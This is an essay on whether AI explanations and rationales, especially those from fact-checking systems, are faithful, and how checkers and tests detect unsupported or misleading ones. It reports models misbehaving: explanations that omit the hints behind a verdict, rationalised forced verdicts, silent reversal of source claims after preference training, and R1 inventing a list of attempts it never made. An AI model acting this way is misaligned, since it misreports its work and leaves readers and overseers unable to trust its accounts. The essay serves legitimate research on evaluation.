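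Hong and Roth (2026) also tested people in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* They showed 28 participants a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and asked them to predict GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. Participants predicted first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalised gain of about 5%. With 700 predictions in each round, that is 14 more correct answers, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

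The participants' comments suggest why the explanations helped so little. People did well when the follow-up question depended on a criterion stated in the explanation. Often it depended on something the explanation hadn't mentioned, and sometimes a vivid detail misled people. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this as a sign of how the model would answer about police officers.

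Language-model judges gained far more in the same study, about 30 percentage points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. These figures cover explanations by three models. The judges could decline to guess, so part of their gain may come from guessing more often. A large gain for a language model is also poor evidence that people will benefit. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) adds that a language model can bypass the explanation and predict by other means.

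The human study shows that explanations can raise confidence much more than accuracy, but it doesn't refute Mayne and colleagues' result. GPT-4 is an old model, the sample was small, and an explanation of one general-knowledge answer may not contain the facts needed to answer another question.

### Measured influence and the model's own account

Researchers can measure what influenced a model's output instead of asking the model. Feature attribution does this by changing parts of the input and recording how the output changes. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) turned such measurements into sentences like "The model mainly relies on the following sentences" and compared them with explanations the models wrote themselves.

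Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5 mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows how much each kind of explanation raised the share of exactly correct predictions, in percentage points.

| Explanation given to the predictor | Gain across the three models |
|---|---|
| The model's chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
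| The most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The most influential sentence and words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| A rationale written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The measured influences, reworded by GPT-4o mini | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential words | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Rationales written after the answer, the kind that fact-checking systems usually print, did much worse than a quotation of the most influential sentence. Rewording the measurements more fluently removed most of their value.

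The chain of thought seems to have helped by giving the predictor information about the passage rather than about the model. In one case the predictor first expected the model to give a founding date for the "Office of Eastern Medicine". It correctly changed its prediction to "no answer" after reading in the chain of thought that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine. That fact would have helped it predict any careful reader. Consistent with this, Llama 3's chain of thought added 24.0 points when the predictor had to predict Llama 3 and an average of 18.2 points when it had to predict the other two models.

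The follow-up questions were also chosen at random from those about the same passage, so a short rationale for one answer was often irrelevant to the next. Mayne and colleagues used pairs that differed in only one or two features, which may be why brief explanations did so much better in their experiment.

### When the cause is surprising

Karvonen and colleagues present the most direct challenge to the positive case. They studied behaviour in open-ended conversations, mostly with real users. An investigating model looks for something odd in a target model's replies, edits the prompt, and samples new replies to see which edits remove the oddity. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a computer function called "randomNum(max, min)" in 26 of 30 replies. The names of the two inputs had misled the model, since the error appeared in 1 of 30 replies after the investigator renamed them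 "a" and "b".

These experiments produce claims known to be true or false, such as "renaming the inputs would change the behaviour". Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B to explain their own odd behaviour, before any training to do so. Five other models, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, judged the claims no more accurately with these explanations than without them.

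Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the choice of task may explain the contrast with Mayne and colleagues, and the details of the two experiments support this:

- A patient in Mayne and colleagues' tables has between 8 and 13 features, and the prompt asks the model to list the most important ones. In an open conversation, any phrase could be the cause.
- Karvonen and colleagues selected behaviour because it was unexpected. A model that explains itself with ordinary reasons will often be right about ordinary decisions, but such reasons are unlikely to account for these.
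- Their predictors saw the model's whole reply even without the explanation, while Mayne and colleagues' saw only the answer. A reply often shows some of the model's reasons already, which leaves less for an explanation to add.

Another example shows how an ordinary reason can fail. Qwen3-8B, this time with its reasoning switched on, had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. With *Phineas and Ferb* at the top of the list, the model picked it in 30 of 30 replies, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the investigator moved the show to the end, the number fell to 4.

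Fact-checking involves both kinds of case. The bus-fare verdict depends on a few stated facts, like a diagnosis from a table, so a model's explanation of it may well be informative. But if the model passed the claim because of an irrelevant phrase in the post, the verdict would resemble Karvonen and colleagues' cases, and there would be little reason to expect the explanation to mention that phrase.

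### What a correct prediction proves

None of these experiments compares an explanation with the computation inside the model. Karvonen and colleagues define an explanation as a claim about behaviour that experiments can test, not an account of internal computation. Mayne and colleagues do say they measure faithfulness, reasoning that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict related answers. That is reasonable, but an explanation can help an observer predict those answers without being faithful.

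An explanation can predict a model's answers perfectly and still misdescribe how the model produced them. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of a sum described carrying the one, although the model had added the numbers another way. Anyone who believed that explanation would still have predicted the model's answers to similar sums.

Conversely, a faithful explanation can lead a reader to predict the system's behaviour wrongly. In the run where the fact-checking system misread 12% as 2%, the rationale "only by 2%" was faithful to the decision. A reader who relied on it would expect the system to reject a claim of a 12% rise, but next time the system would probably read the figure correctly and pass the claim. Mayne and colleagues describe a related gap in their own method. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was choosing arbitrarily because the outcomes were equivalent, and a single answer to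 a second dilemma can't show whether that was true.

The result also depends on which inputs the researchers vary. Zaman and Srivastava note that reasoning detailed enough for an observer to reproduce the model's prediction may still leave out a planted hint. If the professor's opinion appears in both of two questions or in neither, omitting the professor may not lower an explanation's score. Similarly, Mayne and colleagues' tables can show that an explanation left out an effect of age, but not that it left out an effect of the prompt's wording.

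Within the range of inputs tested, however, a correct prediction is evidence about how the model decided as well as how it behaves. If a rationale lets a reader foresee that changing 20% to 12% will reverse the verdict, it has identified something the verdict depended on. This suggests the rationale is faithful about which facts mattered, but doesn't show how the model used them. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a test in which models edited an input so that their own decision would change. Larger models' edits succeeded more often. The study treats this as useful evidence of what a model relies on, but not as direct access to its reasoning. One style of prompt made the edits smaller and closer to what people would choose, but less likely to change the decision.

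A normalised gain is also an average over thousands of cases, so it doesn't show whether a particular rationale is misleading, and a reader can't tell from the wording either. If she can query the model, she can change the fact that the rationale cites and see whether the verdict changes. She then doesn't have to trust the rationale, but she can still use it to choose which fact to change first.

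## Does summarising keep unsupported statements out?

Russo and colleagues found that summarising reduced hallucination but did not eliminate it. We can't tell from this finding how many unsupported statements remain, or whether programs or readers can find them.

### Checking a text claim by claim

A long explanation can be mostly right, so programs usually check it in pieces. George and Stuhlmüller (2023), in *Factored Verification*, describe a simple version:

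1. A language model splits the text into separate claims.
2. A language model compares each claim with the source and estimates the probability that the source supports it.
3. A program multiplies these probabilities and flags the text if the product is too low.

The sentence "The city cut its single fare in March, and ridership rose 12% because cheaper fares attracted new passengers" contains three claims. The transport authority's report supports the fare cut and the 12% rise, but not the claim that cheaper fares attracted new passengers. The whole sentence therefore counts as unsupported, however reasonable that inference is.

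The third step uses the product rule:

P(whole text supported) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If each of ten claims independently has a 0.98 probability of being supported, the probability that all ten are supported is 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82, so almost one such text in five would contain an unsupported claim. For twenty claims, the probability is about 0.67. A fixed threshold on this probability will therefore flag long texts more often than short ones, even if the individual claims are equally reliable.

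The rule assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one claim doesn't change the probability of a mistake in another. George and Stuhlmüller adopt the assumption for simplicity. It often fails, since a model that misreads 12% as 2% may repeat the wrong figure in three sentences. Without the assumption, the combined probability for ten claims at 0.98 can be anywhere from 0.80, if no two errors ever occur together, to 0.98, if they always do.

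George and Stuhlmüller tested the method on HaluEval, a benchmark that pairs each document with one faithful summary and one containing a subtle hallucination, so guessing would score 50%. ChatGPT classified 71.2% of summaries correctly when it checked each claim separately, and 63.3% when it listed and checked them all in one reply. GPT-4 barely improved, scoring 76.2% with the method and 75.5% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

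The researchers then had models answer research questions by summarising eight abstracts. GPT-4's checks flagged an average of 1.26 claims per GPT-4 summary as unsupported. The researchers inspected about a hundred verdicts and agreed with every "supported" verdict but only 66% of the "unsupported" ones, which suggests a true rate of about 0.84 unsupported claims per summary. This estimate fell to 0.46 after GPT-4 revised its summaries using critiques of the flagged claims. However, the same kind of check counted the errors before and after revision, so part of the drop may reflect changes that satisfied the checker without correcting errors. When GPT-4 had to find its own mistakes without separate checks, the number of detected hallucinations rose.

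Specialised checkers have since become much cheaper. FaithLens (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a small model trained to decide whether a document supports a claim and to explain its decision. Its macro F1 averaged 86.4 out of 100 across 12 datasets, about the same as GPT-5.2's 86.1. Checking 1,200 examples cost about $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2. Splitting the claims into simpler facts barely changed the scores, which moved to 86.6 and 85.9. The inputs were already individual claims, so these results don't show that a model can check a whole article at once.

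FaithLens's explanations are themselves rationales for a verdict. Its training rewarded explanations that led a weaker model to the correct verdict, whether or not they described how FaithLens reached its own. GPT-4.1 rated the explanations highly, but it rated only those for correct verdicts. A user also needs to know how convincing the explanations are when FaithLens is wrong.

### The 80% figure

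Kim and colleagues report that 80% of ChatGPT's explanations contained hallucinated details, based on a test of 20. GPT-3.5 wrote these explanations for claims from PolitiHop, a dataset of political claims that each require several pieces of evidence. Paid annotators checked every sentence for nine types of error. Separately, GPT-4 Turbo scored explanations for the full test set from 1 to 5, using four versions of the scoring instructions.

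| How GPT-3.5 wrote the explanation | Faithful, according to people | Errors found by people | Range of automatic scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 20% (4 of 20) | 25 | 4.70–4.92 |
| Chain of thought | 5% (1 of 20) | 42 | 4.76–4.96 |
| Revising its own draft | 20% (4 of 20) | 32 | 4.70–4.89 |
| Revising after a debate | 30% (6 of 20) | 17 | 4.82–4.99 |

The automatic scores were close to the maximum even for chain of thought, where people accepted one explanation in 20. Kim and colleagues found that agreement between the automatic scores and people's judgements ranged from 0.008 to 0.150 on Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. The judge did slightly better when it scored single sentences and had the list of error types.

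"Hallucinated" is too strong a word for the 80%, because the nine error types include incoherent reasoning and irrelevant evidence. One of the errors Kim and colleagues give as an example is a sentence about the comedian Jeff Foxworthy being famous for his "redneck" jokes. The evidence states this outright, but the sentence is irrelevant. They give no breakdown by type, so the share of explanations with an unsupported statement could be well below 80%.

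Their proposed remedy was the debate, in which two agents look for errors, one with the list of error types and one without, and exchange findings until a third agent decides that they agree. A fourth then revises the explanation. This produced only two more faithful explanations than a plain prompt did, and the worked example shows that the debaters can agree on a mistake. A draft correctly noted that a claim "suggests" Foxworthy wrote a certain list. Both debaters ended up calling this an error because the claim was false, although the draft was only describing what the claim suggested.

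### Hiding the citations

*Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations* (Xing, Baldwin and Lau, 2025) tests whether citations in explanations point to the right evidence. The researchers had models explain the verdicts on 100 PolitiHop claims, citing numbered passages. One claim was that Facebook would donate a dollar for every share of a photograph of a sick boy, and passage 9 stated that Facebook makes no such donations. The researchers removed the citations of passage 9 and asked annotators which sentences should cite it. If the annotators pick the same sentences that originally cited it, the citation was probably accurate.

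The score is F1, which combines the share of the annotators' choices that were right with the share of the original citations they found. When annotators tested one passage per explanation, GPT-4's explanations averaged 0.63 if people had selected the evidence and 0.74 if GPT-4 had. When GPT-4 replaced the annotators and tested every passage, the averages were 0.67 with evidence selected by people and 0.60 with evidence selected by GPT-4.

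Xing and colleagues also counted how many explanations were "fully attributed", using a threshold of 0.6. When GPT-4 scored its own explanations, 31% qualified with evidence selected by people and 9% with evidence selected by GPT-4. The researchers conclude that having people select the evidence matters a great deal.

The product rule suggests another reason for much of the drop. People selected 3.2 passages per claim on average, and GPT-4 selected 5.1. If each passage has a 69% chance of passing, about 31% of explanations with 3.2 passages will pass on all of them, but only about 15% of those with 5.1. This rough calculation again assumes independence, but it leaves only the fall from 15% to 9% for worse evidence to explain. (Kong and colleagues object to retrieved evidence more generally, on the ground that it adds noise.)

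The percentages also depend heavily on the judge. They were 66% and 35% with GPT-3.5 as judge, and 19% and 8% with a small Mistral model. GPT-4's answers were closest to people's, scoring 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Two entailment models scored 0.29 and 0.34, probably because they assessed each sentence without the rest of the explanation.

A statement can fail the test and still be supported. Two passages may support the same sentence, and the prompt told the models to use every passage they received, including any irrelevant ones. The experiment therefore measures how reliably a reader can follow the citations to check a statement.

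### Tracing an error to the step that caused it

Many systems summarise in stages. They condense each document, merge the results, and write the explanation from the merged text, so an error at any stage can reach the reader. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VeriTrail*, check each claim by working backwards:

1. A model looks for relevant sentences in the texts that fed directly into the final output, and judges whether they support the claim.
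2. If they do, the next check covers the inputs to the texts that supplied those sentences.
3. If they don't, the next check covers the inputs to all the texts just examined, in case the search missed something.
4. The process stops when it has reached the original source, when it has nothing left to check, or after a set number of consecutive failures.

If a claim has support at some stage but none in the source, VeriTrail takes the last check that found support and attributes the error to the stage that produced the supporting text. In the run where the fact-checking system misread 12% as 2%, the recorded answer supports the rationale "only by 2%", but the authority's report does not. VeriTrail would attribute that error to the step that answered the question. The model selects evidence by returning sentence numbers, and a program discards any number that doesn't exist, so every sentence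 it quotes exists.

Metropolitansky and Larson used summaries of 22 books averaging 118,000 tokens, and answers to 20 questions based on 1,479 news articles. People judged whether each claim had support. The published results imply that about 14% of claims in the book summaries and 25% in the news answers lacked full support. Each cell in the table gives the result for books first, then news.

| Method | Share of unsupported claims it flagged | Share of flagged claims that were unsupported |
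|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, stopping after one failure | 86.5% / 89.8% | 44.1% / 55.1% |
| VeriTrail, stopping after three | 70.8% / 55.9% | 75.6% / 84.5% |
| Searching the source for relevant passages | 69.8% / 57.5% | 39.6% / 66.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with the whole source | 31.2% / 70.1% | 33.7% / 29.4% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini with as much of the source as fits | 17.7% / 29.1% | 68.0% / 60.7% |

Stopping after one failure finds most of the unsupported claims but raises many false alarms. Allowing three failures gives the search more chances to find support, which prevents most false alarms but misses 29% of the unsupported claims about books and 44% of those about news. A publisher with editors to review the flags would probably prefer to stop after one failure. Giving a model the whole book worked poorly, although models released since may handle long sources better.

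### Rates for models released in 2026

Vectara, a company that sells question-answering software, publishes a leaderboard of how often models hallucinate when they summarise. The models summarise articles from a private collection, and the company's own detector looks for unsupported statements. CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* (2026) reproduces results from May 2026:

| Model | Summaries flagged |
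|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.0% |

The percentages are the share of summaries with at least one unsupported claim. If each summary contained ten independent claims, a rate of 10% would mean that about one claim in a hundred was unsupported. The largest Claude model in the table did worse than the smallest, so greater general ability doesn't guarantee a lower rate. The list did not yet include Claude Opus 4.8 or Gemini 3.5 Flash, and newer models may do better.

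These figures are only a rough guide. People also quote a rate of about 3% for Sonnet 4.6, perhaps because Vectara has used both an older set of articles and a newer one designed to be harder. The detector also makes mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 5% of faithful summaries, those false alarms would make up about half of a reported 10% hallucination rate. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), which describes Vectara's work, acknowledges that trained detectors and model judges both still struggle to identify hallucinations.

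The company's second leaderboard, FaithJudge, uses a language model as the judge and gives it examples annotated by people. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates from 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.74% for Qwen2.5-72B, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 16.05%. FaithJudge tests question answering and data description as well as summarising, so the two leaderboards are not directly comparable.

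Both the task and the unit of counting affect the result. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026) measures how often the conclusions models draw from databases are true but unsupported by their inputs. Averaged over three databases, the rate per conclusion was 0.61% for Gemini 3 Flash and 4.08% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) asks models about things that do not appear in a supplied document. With about 32,000 tokens of text, only 7 of 35 models, at their best settings, invented an answer less than 10% of the time. No model stayed below 10% with 200,000 tokens. Asking about something absent prompts models to invent answers in a way that asking for a summary does not, but the result is still a reason to keep sources short. It also suggests that a system should let the model answer that the evidence is missing.

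### Sources that contradict what the model has learned

Most tests use sources that don't conflict with what a model has learned. But fact-checkers often work with false or contested material, and a model may change the claims in such material when summarising it. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of short documents to test this in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*. The documents in each pair differ only in their main claim, which agrees with what models have learned in one document and conflicts with it in the other. Each document presents its claim as the finding of a large study, and the model has to summarise the document.

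The researchers count a summary as faithful if it reports the claim unchanged, even if it adds a separate note of disagreement. With a plain prompt, all 22 models and training checkpoints summarised agreeable claims faithfully more often than conflicting ones, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. The gap was 7.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 26.1 points for the 70-billion-parameter version.

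Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, but mostly because it openly refused to summarise documents. On safety-related topics, such as health misinformation and social bias, it refused 46.6% of the conflicting documents and silently reversed the claim in only 1.3%. Zahraei and colleagues define a faithful model as one that follows its input or explicitly says when it does not, so it is odd to count an open refusal as unfaithful. A refusal gives the fact-checker no summary, but it doesn't mislead her about the source.

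Tulu 3 70B, an open model, is a better example of the danger. It reversed the claim without notice in 6.2% of safety-related cases after training on example answers, and in 46.9% after further training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Dhoot and colleagues also found that preference training made a related model's explanations less likely to mention the hints it had followed. Zahraei and colleagues caution that the cause may be the preferences in the data rather than the training method. When they rebuilt the pairs to prefer faithful summaries of conflicting sources, the gap in their own smaller model fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

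Ordinary factual disagreements matter less than disagreements on safety-related topics. When the open models had to state the document's claim in one sentence, the average gap was 30.6 points for safety-related topics, 9.5 for facts and mathematics, and 0.5 for matters of opinion. A transport report that contradicts what a model learned about last year's ridership is therefore a smaller risk than a post about vaccines, but not a negligible one.

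The researchers also tested seven models on 328 real posts containing health misinformation. With a plain prompt, between 37.2% and 45.7% of the summaries were unfaithful by their standard. But only two of the 4,592 responses, which included those written with chain of thought, reversed a claim. Most of the unfaithful summaries softened the claim, for example by writing that a post "alleges" something it had stated as fact. Many editors would consider that good practice, so these rates overstate the harm.

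Telling models to be faithful raised the share of faithful summaries by a median of 8.8 points across 15 models, but lowered it for five of them. Without the instruction, Gemma 3 12B often reported the claim and added a separate disclaimer. The instruction ruled out these disclaimers by prohibiting any added knowledge or opinion, and Gemma's share of faithful summaries fell by 26.3 points on one group of safety topics. The similar restriction in Zarharan and colleagues' prompt might have the same side effect.

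Claim-by-claim checking should catch a reversed claim, because the source contradicts it. It is less suited to catching a softened claim, and it cannot detect an omission, because the program only tests statements that appear in the summary.

### Whether readers catch the errors that remain

Unsupported statements in summaries are often hard to notice. George and Stuhlmüller found summaries that slightly exaggerated a result or presented a study's purpose as its outcome. One abstract stated that researchers had investigated whether certain family doctors secured shorter waiting times for their patients, but the summary reported that the doctors had secured them. George and Stuhlmüller write that they would probably have missed many such errors without GPT-4's critiques. When they hired people without specialist knowledge to evaluate claims, agreement between raters on unsupported claims was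 only 38%.

In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's justification helps people judge its answer. They gave 19 students answers to 40 competition mathematics problems, some with the model's justification and some without. The students correctly judged whether an answer was right 83.6% of the time without the justification and 80.9% with it. The difference of four judgements out of 152 is too small to show that justifications do harm, but the result suggests that they gave these students little help.

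The researchers call the property they are after *error verifiability*, and measure it by sorting answers into four groups. The groups depend on whether the answer is right and whether a rater judges it correctly without the justification. They then calculate how often a rater who has the justification judges correctly in each group, and average the four results:

v_bal = ¼ (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP)

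TP and FP are the right and wrong answers that the first rater accepted, and FN and TN are the right and wrong answers that she rejected. The equal weights prevent a rater from scoring well just by trusting a model that is usually right. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

Zhu and colleagues used language models as raters and found that more accurate models tended to score lower. In one model, Tulu 3.1 8B, preference training made errors harder to detect. On a set of school mathematics problems, raters caught 71.7% of the wrong answers in the FP group before this training and 60.2% after. The researchers suggest that more fluent writing removed the cues that something was wrong.

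Rewriting justifications in a simpler or more structured style did not reliably help, and neither did making the model sound uncertain when its confidence was low. For factual questions, it helped to split the justification into claims, have a stronger model check each one, and mark the doubtful claims in the text. This raised v_bal by 0.026 to 0.086 in every combination of model and dataset tested.

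That experiment used no source documents, and its raters were programs, so the benefit for people reading summaries is uncertain. Someone reading a summary about bus fares also has to open the transport report to check it, whereas a student can check a mathematical answer by solving the problem. A checker would still reduce that work if it marked "because cheaper fares attracted new passengers" as unsupported and linked each of the other claims to its passage. The reader would then know which statement to doubt and where to check the rest.

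## Does the explanation report what decided the verdict?

A checker can mark unsupported statements in an explanation but not missing facts. Suppose the explanation of the bus-fare verdict reads: "The claim is false. The city cut its single fare in March, ridership rose over the year, and two new routes opened." The transport authority's report supports every statement about the buses, so the checker would mark nothing. Yet the explanation omits the 12%, which was the system's only reason for rejecting the claim.

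Comparing the explanation with the whole report would reveal the missing figure, but it would also reveal hundreds of others, because a short summary leaves out nearly everything. The report doesn't show which fact affected the verdict. To find out, researchers change something the verdict might depend on and see whether the verdict changes.

### Deleting the cited evidence

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, do this with the sentences a model cites:

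1. The model reads a claim and a set of numbered sentences. It answers "support", "refute" or "not enough information", and cites the sentences behind its answer.
2. A program deletes the cited sentences, and the model judges the claim again from the rest.
3. The program repeats the deletion, for four rounds in all.

A model that depends on its evidence should switch its verdict to "not enough information" once that evidence is removed. Removing evidence once isn't enough to test this, because a document may support a claim in several places and the model may have found another supporting sentence.

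The main score is

immediate sensitivity = 1 − a₁ / a₀

where a₀ is accuracy with all the sentences and a₁ is accuracy after the first deletion. "Accuracy" still means agreement with the original label, so here a model ought to lose it. The table gives results on FEVER, a dataset of claims about Wikipedia articles, with the score multiplied by 100. The accuracies after deletion follow from the published scores.

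| Model | Accuracy with all sentences | After one deletion | After four | Immediate sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 87% | 39% | 19% | 54.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 20% | 1% | 75.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 47% | 27% | 43.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96% | 86% | 86% | 10.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with deletions | 96% | 1% | 0% | 99.1 |

The model with ordinary fine-tuning was the most accurate, and its citations matched the annotators' evidence better than GPT-4o mini's did. But deleting the sentences it cited hardly affected its verdicts. Its training examples always included the evidence, so it may have learned never to answer "not enough information". That can't be the whole explanation, because guessing between the other two labels would not normally be right 86% of the time. Deng and colleagues attribute the stable verdicts to facts the model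 memorised in training, though clues in the wording of the claims might also contribute.

The result shows that the cited sentences were not necessary for the verdicts, but not that the model ignored them. If the model could settle a claim from either the evidence or its memory, deleting the evidence would not change the verdict, even if the model had used it. A reader of "false, because the report gives 12%" would also expect a different verdict if the report had given 20%. Testing this requires replacing the figure rather than deleting it.

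For the last row of the table, the researchers trained Llama on each claim twice, once with the evidence and once without it, when the correct answer was "not enough information". This trains the model on exactly what the test measures, but the behaviour carried over to three datasets it had not trained on, where it scored 92 to 96. On one of these, a set of climate claims, its accuracy was lower than after ordinary fine-tuning (75% compared with 84%).

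### Fixing the verdict and letting the model fill in the reasons

Most language models write from left to right, so either the verdict or the justification has to come first. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and can fill them in any order. A researcher can therefore fix any part of the output and let the model complete the rest. In *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, Devasier (2026) gave one such model, LLaDA-8B, 500 real-world claims with evidence about each. The model had to label each claim supported or refuted and give a short justification.

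LLaDA generated its final verdict within the first few steps, even when the prompt asked for the justification first. The order of the verdict and justification in the text therefore didn't show which one the model had produced first.

Devasier then gave the model the wrong verdict and had it write the justification. In 44% of cases the justification contradicted the forced verdict and supported the right one. In the other 56% it supported the wrong verdict, through faulty logic (37%), invented facts (13%) or other failures (6%). One claim was that Jammu and Kashmir had been removed from a United Nations list of unresolved disputes. The model wrote that the claim was true because the dispute had never been on the agenda, "indicating it has been removed". The fact comes from the evidence and only the inference is bad, so a checker that looks for unsupported facts could easily miss the error.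 Such a checker is better suited to catching invented facts, which were much less common than faulty logic.

Devasier then tested the reverse direction by fixing the justifications from the first test, hiding words such as "true" and "supported", and letting the model fill in only the verdict. Its accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 97.1% when it received justifications written by people. So the verdict does follow the justification when the justification is already there. Accuracy also fell, from 86.2% to 71.9%, when the model had to write 90% of the text before giving its verdict. It often had the right verdict early on but changed it as its own flawed justification grew longer.

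LLaDA normally chooses the verdict before it writes the justification, so a justification that could change a verdict did not necessarily produce the one beside it. The study covers one model with single runs, and the justifications were only about 48 tokens long. Devasier suggests that choosing between two labels with the evidence supplied may be too easy to require deliberation.

### Changing the labels on two summaries

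Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, study models that judge which of two summaries is better. They begin with a formal definition, in which an explanation e of a ranking r is faithful if

Pr(r | X, e) = Pr(r | X)

Here X is the evidence in the texts. Under this standard, reading the explanation must not help someone who already knows the evidence predict the ranking. This is odd because a blank explanation would meet the standard. An honest admission that a label swayed the judge would fail, since it helps predict the ranking.

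The experiments test what Tapwal and colleagues call *cue invariance*, which means that the ranking and the explanation should stay the same when someone changes the labels on the summaries but not the texts. In most of the experiments, the two summaries were paraphrases by the same model, so there was little real difference between them. The labels attributed one to a language model and the other to an older kind of program. The judge received no labels, one set of labels, the same labels swapped, or a meaningless badge. In a fifth condition, it received the swapped labels, gave its verdict, and then received labels presented as the true ones.

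Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters acted as judges under three procedures. In the first, they gave a verdict with a brief explanation. In the second, they worked through accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. In the third, "Proof-Before-Preference", they wrote notes with quotations before stating a preference. They could not then change the notes, and had to base their scores and verdict on them alone. The table gives the range across the five judges. Its last two rows come from an experiment in which the researchers padded one summary with redundant text.

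| | Verdict and brief explanation | Criteria first | Notes locked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the unlabelled summaries a tie | About 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |
| Changed the verdict after seeing the "true" labels | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
| Shift towards the padded summary, in percentage points | 4–11 | 9–14 | 0–2 |
| Explanations that echoed the padding, for example by praising detail | 30–55% | 48–70% | 15–26% |

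The second row is the clearest evidence that something other than the texts decided the verdicts, since the texts had not changed. Some judges may have revised only because they had to answer again, and no condition repeats the question without new labels to test this. The low rates for locked notes are also partly due to the many ties, which give the judge less reason to revise. Even so, the padding results also favour locked notes. Asking for criteria alone made the judges more responsive to padding than asking for a plain verdict did, which suggests that judges can use criteria to give respectable reasons for a preference that began with length.

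Two of the other measures are hard to interpret. The first, LAO, divides the movement towards the label by all movement in the verdicts. A judge that changed one verdict in a thousand would get the maximum score of 1 if that change followed the label. The second is the distance between explanations of the same verdict with and without misleading labels, reported as 0.75–0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. The published formula is (1 − cosine similarity) / 2, so these values would require strongly negative similarity, which is implausible for two comments on the same summaries. The figures may instead be another measure the researchers define, the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold. Under either reading, the explanations may have changed in wording but not in the reasons they give. For three of the five judges, at most about 10% of these explanations leaned towards the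 label.

Tapwal and colleagues describe cue invariance as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation. A judge that always picks the longer summary but cites accuracy as its reason would pass every label test. The locked notes don't guarantee faithfulness either, because the judge can see the labels while it writes them.

### Summaries of a model's own reasoning

A system could also explain a verdict by showing the reasoning text that the model wrote before it answered, but several developers show a summary instead. Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* says that users never see the raw chain of thought. A different model writes the summary, which the guide says preserves the "key ideas". On newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, users see a summary only if the developer requests one. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* also says that summaries are optional and the raw text is hidden,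 but it does not say how accurate the summaries are.

Google's *Gemini thinking* goes further by advising developers to study the summaries to see how the model "arrived at its conclusion". This advice treats the summaries as accurate accounts of how the model decided. None of the three companies' descriptions of the summaries includes an error rate.

Anthropic mentions preventing misuse as a reason to withhold the raw text. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that the reasoning of these open models can contain invented content and language that departs from OpenAI's safety policies, so developers should filter, moderate or summarise it before showing it to users. A summary written for such reasons is meant to omit things, and the user can't tell what has been left out.

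Raw reasoning is also hard to read. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) had 100 people rate four kinds of reasoning text, with 25 people for each kind. DeepSeek R1's raw text received the lowest ratings for interpretability and a rating of 4.59 out of 5 for the mental effort it required.

A model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong even when that reasoning is still in its context. In *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) had models play the 24 game, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried many combinations, but its summary of the whole search included only a small subset of them. This is one example, and Lu and colleagues don't report how often it happens.

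They also print a transcript from R1, which had to make 24 from 12, 13, 2 and 8. It found (13 − (12 − 2)) × 8 and then had to list every attempt it had made. R1 listed (13 + 12) × (8 − 2) = 150 and 13 × 2 × (12 − 8) = 104 first, though it had tried neither, and presented the solution as its third attempt. Its reasoning text contains the words "let's simulate generating some attempts". All the sums are correct, so a reader can detect the invented attempts only by comparing the list with the reasoning text.

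### Two links

A summary of a model's reasoning reports what decided the answer only if the reasoning text reflects the computation that produced the answer and the summary keeps the part of the text that mattered. For example, if a model defers to an economist's opinion but writes only about fares and ridership, even an accurate summary of that text will omit the economist's influence.

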